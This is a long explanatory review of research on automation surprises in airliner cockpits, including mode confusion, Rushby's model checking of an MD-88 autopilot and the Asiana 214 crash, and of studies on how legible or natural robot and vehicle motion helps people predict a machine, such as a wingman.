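The glideslope signal failed in the simulator at about 3,000 feet. When the system loses the signal at that height, the aircraft keeps descending at the same rate, but the automation no longer follows the beam, which the pilot is relying on it to do. The descent looks and feels the same at first, so a pilot can discover the change only from the instruments or from the aircraft's eventual drift off the correct path.

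Some pilots took several minutes to notice that the glideslope indication had vanished, even though they were looking directly at the display where it had been. An airliner on a normal approach descends at roughly 700 feet per minute, so it would reach the ground from 3,000 feet in a little over four minutes. The researchers did not time the delays, although precise times would have been some of the most useful data in the experiment.

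Sarter and Woods also asked the pilots what the failure would do. Fifty-four per cent knew the consequences at that height, and 15 per cent knew what would happen below 1,500 feet, where both autopilots disconnect. Those percentages would fit 13 pilots but not 20, since 54 per cent of 20 is 10.8, so some pilots probably did not get this part of the test.

### What experience improved

Experience clearly helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees entered a new target and then forgot to engage a mode that would use it, making this mistake nine times in all. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots made it, once each. If experience made no difference, a split at least this unfavourable to the trainees would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. Five of the six trainees also could not describe how to program a temporary descent from cruising height to avoid traffic, while all the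 experienced pilots could.

Most of the experienced pilots made the aborted-takeoff error. Sixteen pilots left out the autothrottle and only six of those tested were trainees, so at least ten of the 14 experienced pilots left it out. By the same arithmetic, at least 13 of the 14 could not predict the full sequence of takeoff indications.

A likely explanation is that pilots learn from the situations they encounter. An airline pilot enters new targets many times on an ordinary working day and may well have to change altitude for traffic, but may go years without aborting a takeoff at low speed. However, the experiment included only six trainees, so it could have missed a fairly large benefit of experience on the rarer events.

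Skill can hide a gap in a pilot's understanding. After takeoff, the pilots had to join a line leading away from a radio beacon. Of the 14 experienced pilots, 13 chose a simple mode on the panel, which is faster and easier at low altitude. Five of the six trainees chose the lateral navigation mode. That mode always flies towards a waypoint, never away from one, so a pilot using it for this task has to create a waypoint farther along the line. None of the trainees realised this, and half of the experienced pilots also had difficulty doing the task that way. On a normal flight, choosing the simple mode would have kept those experienced pilots from using the part of the system they did not understand.

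The pilots had learned a set of methods that worked, and routine flights rarely forced them to go beyond it. The gaps in their knowledge appeared mostly when the researchers put them in rare situations with little time to act, which makes the experiment relevant to comfort scores. "I never knew that I did not know this", one pilot said afterwards. Sarter and Woods suspected that pilots were overconfident, but they did not measure comfort, and they could not measure calibration because they did not ask for a confidence rating with each answer.

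Some pilots also made a mistake in a routine task, flying an approach. To start a descent in the approach mode, a pilot must first set a lower height on the panel. Eight of the 20 pilots, five of them experienced, engaged the mode without doing so and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. That visible failure alerted them to the error and gave them a chance to learn from it.

### A more independent aircraft

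The 737-300 belonged to an early generation of highly automated airliners. To find out whether newer designs had solved the problem, Sarter and Woods studied the Airbus A320, whose automation had more authority and could do more without instructions. In 1997 they published a collection of surprises reported by A320 pilots, and in 2000 they published a full-mission simulation study.

Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred on the A320, but the kind of mistake that followed seemed to change. With a simple machine, a user who has lost track of the mode usually gets into trouble by doing something, such as pressing a button that has a different effect in the current mode. A more independent machine can carry out a long series of actions by itself, so a pilot can also get into trouble by doing nothing while it does something undesirable. In the simulation, the researchers saw more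 opportunities for pilots to intervene late or not at all, which they thought might be due to the automation's greater independence and the tighter links between its parts.

Pilots are especially likely to intervene late if they discover the problem only from the aircraft's movement. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, reviewed their own studies and related research and concluded that crews usually find out this way. The displays may have shown for some time that the automation was in the wrong mode, but the crew notices only when the aircraft flies through its target height or past the point where it should have started down. By then, the crew may have too little time to recover.

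The A320 studies make it harder to dismiss the earlier results as a quirk of one Boeing cockpit. They don't show that more independent automation always makes surprises more frequent, because the two aircraft also differed in their displays and controls, and the researchers did not give the same pilots the same test on both.

### Did the questions test memory or behaviour?

Much of the 20-pilot experiment relied on what pilots said, which could have biased the results in either direction. A pilot who forgot to mention the autothrottle might still disconnect it out of habit during a real aborted takeoff. But a question can also remind a pilot of something that would not have come to mind in flight. Three pilots remembered the autothrottle only after the researchers brought it up, and they would have had no such reminder at 40 knots on a runway. The instructor also told the pilots not to hurry,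 which gave them more time to think than a real emergency would.

Evidence from what pilots do is therefore valuable. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett had 12 airline pilots fly simulated landing approaches using a mode that holds a chosen angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter secretly switched to a mode that holds a chosen rate of descent in feet per minute, and the aircraft began to descend much too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not notice the high descent rate until the aircraft was well off its intended path.

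The two modes are easy to confuse. In one airliner that Sarter and Woods describe, pilots enter the descent angle and the descent rate on the same display, where 2.5 degrees looks almost the same as 2,500 feet per minute. At 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent is about 620 feet per minute, so in the wrong mode the aircraft would descend about four times as fast.

Johnson and Pritchett's pilots only had to notice what the aircraft was doing, so the result can't be a failure to recall facts under questioning. But it is evidence more about attention than about knowledge, because the ten pilots may have understood both modes and not checked which one was active. Together, the two experiments suggest that pilots can lose mode awareness either because their mental model is wrong or because they have a good model but don't check which mode is active.

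The failure rates in these experiments are a poor guide to how often surprises happen in service, because Sarter and Woods chose events they already knew to be troublesome. Their 20 volunteers also flew only one type of aircraft, in the early 1990s, and training and displays may have improved since.

On ordinary flights, surprises seem to be fairly rare and mostly harmless. *Automation surprise*, a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, found an average of about three per pilot per year. Fewer than 10 per cent of the cases it covered led to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong height or speed. Woods and Sarter also concluded that most breakdowns between crews and automation in service have no significant consequences, partly because skilled pilots catch and correct them. But a survey can count only the surprises that pilots noticed. For example, a pilot who would forget the autothrottle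 in an aborted takeoff, but has never had to abort one, would have no such surprise to report.

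## How does an automation surprise come about?

According to Woods and Sarter, an automation surprise starts when what the pilot expects the automation to do differs from what it will actually do. Usually nobody notices for a while, and then the aircraft does something unexpected.

*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) quotes two reports that airline captains sent to a NASA safety database in 2007, which show how automation surprises happen on ordinary flights. In one, a DC-9 was flying level at about 34,000 feet when the first officer cleaned the controls with a wet wipe and knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb mode. The aircraft climbed slowly, and because of light turbulence the crew did not notice until an alarm sounded at 34,250 feet.

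In the other report, a Boeing 737 was turning to an assigned heading when it flew through the wake of another aircraft. The automation switched from the mode that follows the selected heading to one that does not. Neither pilot noticed until a controller told them to correct their heading, and the aircraft ended up about 70 degrees off course.

### From trigger to discovery

The trigger can be a mistaken input, like the wet wipe, or an indirect mode change, like the one in the wake. The pilot now has a false belief about the automation, but the belief has no visible effect as long as the real mode and the believed mode would move the aircraft the same way. If a pilot wrongly believes that the autopilot will level off at 10,000 feet, the climb looks as expected until the aircraft reaches 10,000 feet.

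Crews usually discover the error only from the aircraft's movement, so they may have very little time to correct it. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute that fails to level off will be 1,000 feet too high after 30 seconds, and 1,000 feet is the usual vertical gap between airliners.

Discovery also creates extra work, because the pilot has to find out what the automation is doing when there is least time to do so. Woods and Sarter describe an "escalation principle": the more trouble a flight is in, the more its crew has to monitor, work out and communicate. If the automation is awkward to use, the work of using it also falls mostly on the busiest moments.

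In some accidents, a series of omissions and misjudgements turns a small problem that the crew could have fixed into a dangerous one. Woods and Sarter call these "going sour" accidents. They are rare, partly because they usually require several problems at once, such as a tired crew, an unusual situation and a late handover from the automation to the pilot.

### The three factors behind most surprises

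Woods and Sarter concluded that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without a person having just directed it to, the user's mental model of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

The combination matters because each factor can be harmless alone. Airliners change modes by themselves on every flight, but a pilot who expects the change isn't surprised. A gap in the pilot's mental model matters less if the display makes the next action obvious. Weak feedback matters less if the machine does only what someone has just told it to do, but an autonomous wingman also acts without a new instruction.

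Training explains many of the gaps in pilots' knowledge. In the presentation *What's it doing now?*, Boeing researcher Mumaw (2000) describes how pilots who moved to a new aircraft learned the basics of its automation in training and had to pick up the rest on the job, without a teacher. The system was complex enough to seem inconsistent, and pilots ended up with a limited set of procedures and no underlying model for reasoning about new situations.

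In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe measured such gaps by asking 202 airline pilots to explain events in which working automation had surprised a crew. They could use 178 of the questionnaires. The easiest event to explain was an aircraft turning too late to line up with the runway, for which 83 per cent of the pilots gave only acceptable explanations. A pilot flying by hand could overshoot in the same way. The hardest was a descent in which the aircraft missed its height restrictions even though the pilot had programmed them properly. Just 21 per cent gave only acceptable explanations, and 61 per cent gave none. The flight computer does the calculations for such a descent, and pilots can't see them.

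The captains in the study had spent an average of about 9,400 hours in automated aircraft, and the first officers about 2,100. The captains rated the flight management system as more predictable and more understandable than the first officers did, but their explanations of it were not measurably better.

Still, across all the pilots, those who rated the system as more predictable tended to explain it better. The questionnaire covered situations that some pilots' own aircraft might never produce, so a poor answer does not prove that a pilot would have trouble at work.

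Norman (1989) argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* that the trouble came from inappropriate feedback and interaction, not from too much automation. If Norman was right, a designer could reduce surprises by making the automation show more clearly what it is doing, without making it less independent.

Rosenkrans describes two attempts to do that. US guidance for new airliners calls for something eye-catching, such as a flashing box, when a mode that was on standby becomes active. A Boeing concept for a future cockpit cut the number of modes from about 25 on a typical airliner to seven and used labels that describe the flight path, such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN". These labels are easy to understand, but a pilot can't learn from "LEFT TURN" alone why the aircraft is turning or when the turn will end.

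### A climb that did not stop at 5,000 feet

All three factors were present in a surprise during a NASA simulator study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, retells the event and shows how a computer could have found the problem in advance.

A crew flying an MD-88 airliner was at 2,100 feet and had permission to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet on the panel, which armed *altitude capture*, the function that makes the aircraft stop climbing at the chosen height. The captain also selected vertical speed mode, which holds a chosen rate of climb, and set the rate to about 2,000 feet per minute.

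Just above 4,000 feet, the aircraft was close enough to its target altitude for the autopilot to start levelling off. The autopilot switched to a separate levelling-off mode and disarmed altitude capture, which was no longer needed. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to climb faster. This put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode, but with altitude capture off, it would not stop the climb.

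For roughly 15 seconds the aircraft did what the captain wanted. It then climbed through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute, and the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The captain pressed altitude hold, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a warning sounded.

The captain's explanation was wrong, because altitude capture had armed and then disarmed itself. Noticing a surprise does not automatically correct the mental model that led to it. A captain who concluded that the button had not worked might press it more carefully next time and then make the same mistake with the wheel.

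### The same climb as two state machines

Rushby treats both the autopilot and the pilot's mental model as *state machines*. A state machine is a list of the conditions a system can be in, with rules for how each event moves it from one condition to another. A computer starts the two machines together, feeds both the same events and checks whether they still agree. A surprise is possible if any sequence of events makes them disagree.

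The mental model in this example is simple. Once the pilot arms altitude capture, the aircraft will stop at the chosen height unless the pilot disarms it. The real autopilot will stop there if altitude capture is armed or if it is already levelling off. The two agree as long as

$$\text{pilot expects a stop} \iff (\text{capture is armed}) \ \text{or} \ (\text{mode} = \text{levelling off}).$$

The computer found this sequence:

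| Event | Autopilot's mode | Capture armed? | Does the pilot expect a stop? | Will the aircraft stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| The pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The aircraft nears the chosen height | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| The pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

The mental model leaves out the levelling-off mode, but this does no harm until the last row. Every useful mental model leaves something out, and it is hard to know which omissions are safe. The safety of this one depends on whether the pilot touches the vertical speed control during the few seconds of levelling off.

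The search took about a quarter of a second. The design was also hard to repair. Two other researchers had suggested keeping altitude capture armed until the aircraft reached the chosen height. When Rushby made that change, the search found that pressing altitude hold during the climb would now disarm capture without the pilot expecting it.

Rushby fixed that too, and the computer found a third problem. If a pilot pressed the capture button again to cancel the capture while the aircraft was levelling off, the pilot would see the capture disarm, but the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button during levelling off, and the search found no more disagreements.

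Rushby then added a forgetful pilot, whose belief about altitude capture could flip at any moment. This produced many disagreements, but they no longer affected any of the pilot's own actions once the cockpit had a light showing whether capture was armed and the pilot checked it before touching the controls. Good feedback can therefore make up for a bad memory, but only if the pilot looks at it.

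A display can also leave out information that a pilot needs, however closely the pilot watches it. Rushby cites Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann's finding that an autopilot's display did not give pilots enough information to predict the results of some actions. Degani and Heymann published a method in 2002 for comparing the machine, the user's model and the display. If a display looks the same in two states but the same button has different effects in them, a pilot who has no other way to tell the states apart can only guess what the button will do.

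This approach checks every sequence of events in the model, including ones that a test pilot might never try, but its results depend on the mental model that the analyst supplies. If it finds no error, a pilot with that mental model would not be surprised, but real pilots may have other models. Rushby also did not know how accurately the example represented a real MD-88 autopilot, and the method leaves out the pilot's attention and workload. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby later combined the method with simulations of pilots and automation over time in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (2013).

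### Do pilots look at the mode display?

On the MD-88, the only sign that altitude capture had disarmed was that a label disappeared from the mode display. A pilot might not look at the display, or might look and not realise what the change meant. Sarter, Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tried to separate these possibilities in an experiment.

In the study Mumaw describes, twenty airline pilots, ten captains and ten first officers, each flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers recorded the pilots' actions and eye movements, and afterwards tested their mental models of the automation. Three times per flight, they artificially changed a mode label to see whether the pilot would notice. They also arranged ordinary complications, such as a change of runway and a turn away from the programmed route, after which the pilot had to get the automation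 back on its planned path.

The results, published in 2007, showed both kinds of failure. Pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and height, much more than at the mode display. They often did not check that the mode they selected had engaged, and often missed automatic mode changes. Sometimes they looked at a mode label but did not work out how it would affect the aircraft's behaviour. The researchers linked these problems to gaps in the pilots' knowledge as well as to the displays.

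In Boeing research that Rosenkrans cites, pilots missed 30 to 40 per cent of the mode changes on the main flight display, even though a green box briefly highlighted each one. Many of those changes would have been routine, and missing one does little harm if the pilot was expecting it.

Eye-tracking gives only limited evidence of what a pilot understands. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that people can look at an indication without understanding it, and can know about something they have not looked at. For example, a pilot who has just selected a mode may know the mode without checking the label. Eye-tracking recordings are most useful alongside evidence of what the pilot knew, such as the mental-model test in the 747 experiment.

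Where pilots look and what they understand also affect each other. Mumaw argues that pilots' knowledge guides their monitoring, because a pilot who expects a mode change knows when and where to look for it. Telling pilots to watch the display more closely will therefore help less if they don't know what to watch for.

### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, was approaching San Francisco in good weather but was too high. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, with an instructor in the other seat. To descend faster, the pilot selected flight level change, a mode that flies the aircraft to the height set on the panel. The crew had already set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was at about 1,600 feet, so the automation started a climb.

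The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In flight level change mode, this put the autothrottle into "hold", in which it leaves the levers where the pilot puts them and does not control speed. The 737-300's autothrottle behaves similarly during takeoff, but the pilot still expected the 777's autothrottle to maintain speed.

At first, the pilot wanted idle power because the aircraft still had to lose height. The speed then fell below the target of 137 knots, to about 103 knots. The aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

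The autothrottle worked as Boeing had designed it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot had contributed to the accident, and that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described these systems inadequately. The mode display showed the word "HOLD", but the pilots had to notice it and know that it meant the autothrottle was not controlling the speed.

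The crew also made errors that had little to do with the autothrottle's logic. They managed the descent badly from the start. At 500 feet they should have abandoned the approach because it was unstable, but they continued. Neither pilot monitored the speed adequately. At about 200 feet they realised that the aircraft was low and slow, but they did not try to climb away until it was below 100 feet, when it could no longer do so.

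An accurate mental model of the autothrottle would probably have prevented the loss of speed. Even with the wrong model, the crew could have avoided the crash by watching the airspeed or by abandoning the landing at 500 feet. Mode confusion was therefore only one of several causes.

### The dispute over complacency and lost awareness

A common explanation for automation surprises is that pilots trust the automation too much, stop checking it and lose awareness of what it is doing. Researchers call the reduced checking *complacency*. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued in *Human factors and folk models* that concepts like this explain nothing and lead to blaming the operator.

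An accident investigation illustrates their complaint. Suppose investigators say that a crew missed a mode change because it was complacent, and their only evidence of complacency is that the crew missed the change. Calling the crew complacent then only restates what happened. The label also draws attention away from the display and the training, which the next crew will rely on too.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, trace the problem to a habit of treating people as components of a work system. If the person is a component, an accident in which the equipment worked looks like the person's failure. Woods and Sarter also reject this view and describe automation surprises as breakdowns in coordination between people and machines.

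Defenders of the concepts reply that researchers can define and measure them, and that many experiments support them. *Broken components versus broken systems* takes a middle position. It agrees that awareness would be a poor concept if it meant a part that breaks inside one person's head, but argues that the crew and its equipment can have or lose awareness as a system.

Circularity is a strong objection when researchers infer lost awareness from a bad outcome, but a much weaker one when they measure awareness separately. If an experimenter asks a pilot what the aircraft will do at 5,000 feet and the pilot answers wrongly, that answer is evidence that the pilot lacked mode awareness, whether or not the aircraft later flies through 5,000 feet. This is a good reason to use prediction probes.

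De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, compared two explanations using a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots. In the first, from Parasuraman and Manzey, people trust the automation too much, pay less attention to it and lose awareness. In the second, which comes from Rankin, Woltjer and Field and which De Boer and Dekker call the sensemaking model, people interpret what they see through their current picture of the situation until something clearly does not fit, then revise it.

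They asked the pilots about their most recent surprise, and argued that the answers favoured sensemaking on three points:

| What they compared | Excessive-trust model | Sensemaking model | What the pilots reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after the surprise | It may drop considerably | It need not drop | 59 per cent reported no change, and 9 per cent a large drop |
| Who discovered the problem | Often an alarm or a colleague | Often the pilot | 89 per cent discovered it themselves |
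| The main cause | Too much trust and lost awareness | Poor knowledge of the automation | 63 per cent named a system malfunction, and 19 per cent a lack of knowledge |

The last row is the weakest evidence. De Boer and Dekker count "system malfunction" as a sign that pilots did not understand the system, because airliner equipment rarely malfunctions and a pilot can easily mistake normal behaviour for a fault. That is plausible, but the survey did not check whether the systems had failed. If many had, the answers would be poor evidence about the pilots' mental models.

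Excessive trust was also more common than the reported percentage suggests. De Boer and Dekker's 12 per cent is a share of the 315 causes that pilots named, whereas the 63 per cent is a share of the 180 surprises. Pilots named excessive trust in 38 surprises, or 21 per cent. If the figure for lack of knowledge is also a share of the surprises, excessive trust was about as common as lack of knowledge. Lost awareness made up 8 per cent of the causes, but pilots named it in 14 per cent of the surprises.

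The finding that pilots usually discovered the problem themselves is also hard to interpret, because a pilot may prefer to remember being the one who noticed it. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that memory and self-image could have affected the answers.

The survey therefore doesn't rule out the excessive-trust model, and each account could explain some surprises. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) explains an accident through culture and old equipment, but also includes faulty mental models among the causes. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to change the pilots' habits first or the system they work with.

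The answers about trust matter for comfort scores whichever model is right. Most of these pilots said that their trust in the system had not changed at all after the surprise, so high trust after a flight is weak evidence that the flight contained no surprises. Comfort may be more sensitive than trust, and some of the pilots may have quickly understood what happened and had good reason to keep trusting the system.

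### How often pilots report surprises

The best estimate of how often surprises happen comes from the same Dutch survey. *Automation surprise* reports an average of about three per pilot per year and estimates that each pilot has one serious enough to report to the authorities every one to three years. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and on duty periods of more than eight hours. Only one of the surprises that pilots described had damaged an aircraft.

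The link with experience seems to conflict with Mauro and colleagues' finding that more experienced pilots could not explain surprises any better. Both results could be right. Experienced pilots may avoid surprises by sticking to methods they know, as some pilots in the 20-pilot experiment did, without learning much about the rest of the system.

More recently, Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery from startle and surprise*, surveyed 239 pilots at a large European airline, and 217 of them had at some point been startled or surprised in flight. That figure includes lightning strikes and other events unrelated to automation, and covers each pilot's whole career, so it can't give a yearly rate of automation surprises. Only about 7 per cent of the airline's pilots took part, and those who had a surprise to describe may have been more likely to respond.

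A US government and industry working group studied the problem for several years and published its report on flight-path management in 2013. In a passage that De Boer and Dekker quote, the group judged that errors with these systems were significant and that "it has not been possible to mitigate them completely through training". The group thought that training could improve, but that systems this complex also needed other remedies.

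The Dutch figures also suggest that pilots can be slow to learn from their surprises. The typical pilot in the survey flew 28 flights a month, or about 336 a year, so three surprises a year is roughly one every 112 flights. On the flights in between, the automation seems to do what it should, and the next surprise may involve a different part of it.

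## Does natural motion help people predict a machine?

Pilots get few chances to learn from automation surprises, so it would help if they could predict a wingman from experience they already have. That is the best argument for naturalness scores. Fighter pilots spend years watching other people fly, and because an aircraft banks before it turns, they can judge from its roll roughly how hard it is about to turn. If a wingman rolls and turns as a human pilot would, pilots can use that experience from the first flight.

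If the argument is right, people should anticipate natural motion sooner or more accurately than unnatural motion. Much of the research instead measures people's opinions of the robot. *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), for example, notes that people perceive robots with humanlike motion as more predictable and more trustworthy, but this doesn't show that they predict the motion any better. Experiments that time people's reactions provide better evidence.

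### Taking a wooden cube from a robot

In an early experiment of this kind, reported in *Human-Robot Interaction in Handing-Over Tasks* (2008), Huber, Rickert and colleagues had a humanoid robot hand six wooden cubes, one at a time, to each of 12 students. The robot paused for a random time between cubes so that the students could not follow a rhythm.

Each student experienced two kinds of motion. One was *minimum-jerk* motion, which has the lowest possible average squared jerk for a given start, end and duration, and resembles human hand movement. The other was a standard industrial pattern, in which the robot's joints speed up and slow down at constant rates. Movements of both kinds took about 1.2 seconds.

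The students reacted faster to the minimum-jerk motion (0.39 seconds on average) than to the industrial pattern (0.50 seconds). Their reactions also got faster over successive handovers with the minimum-jerk motion, but not with the industrial pattern. These results come from only eight of the students, because the researchers excluded one for a sensor fault and three for correcting their reach partway through.

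The students rated the two motions about equally humanlike but felt safer with the minimum-jerk one. Comfort scores would therefore have been higher for the motion that people reacted to faster, while humanlikeness scores would have shown no difference.

Smoothness may not explain the whole gain. With the industrial pattern, the robot's hand also followed a curved path, reached a higher top speed and shook enough to affect the handover.

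Huber, Kupferberg and colleagues (2013), in *Spatiotemporal Movement Planning and Rapid Adaptation for Manual Interaction*, compared the same two motions on an industrial arm and found a similar advantage, 0.71 seconds against 0.85. They also found that expectations matter in handovers between two people. The receiver began to reach after 0.23 seconds when the giver chose a natural place to hand over the cube, but after 0.53 seconds when a trained giver held it out 20 centimetres to one side. This delay shrank over six handovers if the new place stayed the same, but not if it kept changing.

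The giver in these tests was human, so the motion was about as humanlike as possible. An unexpected destination still added 0.30 seconds, about twice as much as the industrial pattern added with either robot.

To explain the results, Huber and colleagues modelled the receiver as someone who combines a prior expectation of where the cube will arrive with what the giver's movement suggests, and starts to reach once the estimate is precise enough. In one dimension, the uncertainties combine as

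$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{expected}}^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{seen}}^2}$$

where each σ is the standard deviation of an estimate. Suppose the receiver's expectation is good to 6 centimetres, the movement so far gives an estimate good to 8, and the receiver reaches once the combined figure falls below 5. The two together give 4.8 centimetres, so the receiver can start at once. If the movement clearly contradicts the expectation, the model discards the expectation, and the receiver has to keep watching until sight alone gives a figure below 5.

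A pilot could know from agreed tactics where to expect the wingman to go, and natural motion would then help with what the pilot still has to judge by watching. But the pilot could still react more slowly to a naturally moving wingman that goes somewhere unexpected than to an awkward one that goes where it should.

More recent work casts some doubt on the idea that smooth motion helps because it is humanlike. In *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (Keenan and Dessing, 2025), 24 people took a peg from a robot arm in virtual reality. The arm used a smooth, minimum-jerk motion or one of three others, such as constant speed. Smooth motion improved performance, but the benefit seemed to come mainly from how the arm slowed down at the end. A peg that arrives slowly is easier to take even for someone who did not predict where it would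 go. Participants also did better when the arm's movement showed earlier which way they would have to turn their hand to take the peg.

### Predictable motion and legible motion

A machine can move as an observer expects and still give little early information about its goal. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes *predictable* motion, which an observer who already knows the goal would expect, from *legible* motion, which lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly. The paper's experiments confirmed that the two can conflict.

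The usual measure of legibility is a weighted average of the probability that an observer assigns to the true goal:

$$\text{Legibility} = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^{*}\mid \text{path up to } t)\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}$$

Here *G\** is the true goal, *T* is the duration of the movement, and *f(t)* gives more weight to the early part, when the observer most needs the information. A score of 1 would mean that the observer was certain of the true goal from the start.

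The probability comes from a model of the observer, who assumes that the robot moves efficiently:

$$P(G\mid \text{path so far}) \propto P(G)\,\exp\bigl[V_G(S) - V_G(Q)\bigr]$$

*V* is the lowest cost of reaching goal *G* from a given point, *S* is the start and *Q* is the robot's current position. The more the movement has reduced the remaining cost of reaching a goal, the more likely that goal becomes.

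Suppose a robot hand starts 40 centimetres from a row with two cups, one 10 centimetres to the left of centre and the other 10 to the right. It is reaching for the right-hand cup, and the observer initially thinks that either is equally likely. The hand can go straight to the cup, or it can swing out to the right first and curve back, which makes the path about 7 per cent longer. If each centimetre of distance costs 0.3, the model gives these probabilities for the correct cup:

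| Share of the movement completed | Weight | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One quarter | 3 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| One half | 2 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Three quarters | 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.64** | **0.73** |

An observer who waits until they are 80 per cent sure of the goal could act a quarter of the way along the curved path, but only just past halfway along the straight one. The straight path is smoother, because a minimum-jerk movement between two points of rest follows a straight line. If a naturalness score gave higher marks for lower jerk, the straight path would score better even though it reveals its goal later.

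A designer could make a wingman more legible, up to a point, by having it turn early and clearly towards its goal. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that moderate exaggeration made a robot's goal easier to infer. Too much exaggeration confused people and made them less confident about the goal.

The formula also assumes that the true goal is among those the observer is considering. If there were a third cup, far to the right, that the observer didn't know about, a hand reaching for it would look like an especially clear reach for the nearer right-hand cup, and the observer would grow more and more certain of the wrong answer. A pilot who sees a wingman turn north and considers only a no-fly zone or another aircraft as the reason could make the same mistake if the wingman is flying home.

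### Making tea with a robot

Legible motion also helped in a real collaboration. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. The researchers compared legible motion, predictable motion and "functional" motion, which avoided collisions but took an odd, indirect path to the cup. They deliberately chose functional paths that were hard to read.

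The main measure was how long people took to identify the correct cup, either by naming it or by reaching for the right ingredients. When the cups were close together, people were 33 per cent faster with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. Legible motion made no difference when the cups were far apart, since even the direct path soon made the goal obvious.

The time people took to finish the whole order did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion. Some people who guessed the cup early looked back at the robot to check their guess, and lost some of the time they had gained.

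The ratings were a poor guide to these differences. People rated legible and predictable motion about equally safe and comfortable, although they identified the cup much sooner with one than with the other. They gave functional motion, which was the worst, lower ratings, but most were still surprisingly comfortable with it and kept working while the arm was moving. Their main complaint was that it was hard to coordinate with. The researchers suggested that people may trust a robot too much in a laboratory.

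People also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the direct one, and some called it "natural" or "efficient". To check whether they had expected it, the researchers asked 16 other people online to imagine how the robot would reach for a cup and then choose the video that best matched. About 70 per cent of the choices were the direct motion. The people making tea had probably decided afterwards that they would have expected the motion that helped them. A pilot who rates a wingman's predictability after a flight could make the same mistake.

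Other studies give comfort scores more support. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites research in which legible motion improved people's comfort, trust and sense of safety. In the tea experiment, however, comfort stayed the same even when people's ability to infer a goal improved considerably.

### Comfortable and natural driving

Automated cars are closer to wingmen than robot arms are, because people have to judge the motion of a vehicle they aren't steering. Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, tested whether a natural driving style is also comfortable. Twenty-four drivers rode in a moving simulator along a five-mile copy of a real English road. Two of the car's three driving styles, "defensive" and "aggressive", were recordings of human drivers, and the third came from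 a machine-learning program trained on human driving.

The drivers rode with each style twice, once to rate comfort and once to rate naturalness. They rated the driving on each of 24 stretches of road, from −5 to +5. The researchers defined comfortable driving as causing no uneasiness, and natural driving as "closest to your own driving".

The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means the odds of a higher rating were twice as high for the first style as for the second.

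| Comparison | Comfort | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive over machine-learning | 7.21 | 4.98 |
| Defensive over aggressive | 4.01 | 1.92 |
| Aggressive over machine-learning | 1.80 | 2.59 |

The two human styles did better on both measures, and the defensive style did best. In the overall ratings after each ride, however, drivers found the aggressive style more natural than the machine-learning style but not significantly more comfortable. The 11 drivers who scored highest on a test of thrill-seeking found the aggressive style about as natural as the defensive one, but were still more comfortable with the defensive style.

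The comparison was also slightly biased against the machine. Its program looked only one second ahead and changed speed often, so drivers may have disliked its clumsy driving more than the fact that it didn't drive like a human. In the simulator study *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing behaviour*, drivers preferred a system that changed lanes quite differently from the way they did, which suggests that people can like unfamiliar motion if it is done well.

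In *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, Peng, Wei and colleagues later compared the same drivers' ratings with the car's recorded motion, including the highest jerk along the direction of travel on each stretch. After they allowed for other features of the motion, higher jerk went with slightly higher comfort and had no significant link with naturalness. Sideways acceleration had a much stronger link with the ratings, and more of it went with lower scores for both comfort and naturalness. The road required little hard braking, and the peaks in jerk may have been too brief to bother anyone. The wingman's jerk score uses an average instead of a peak, so these results don't refute it, but they show that a programme should test the link between jerk and comfort before relying on it.

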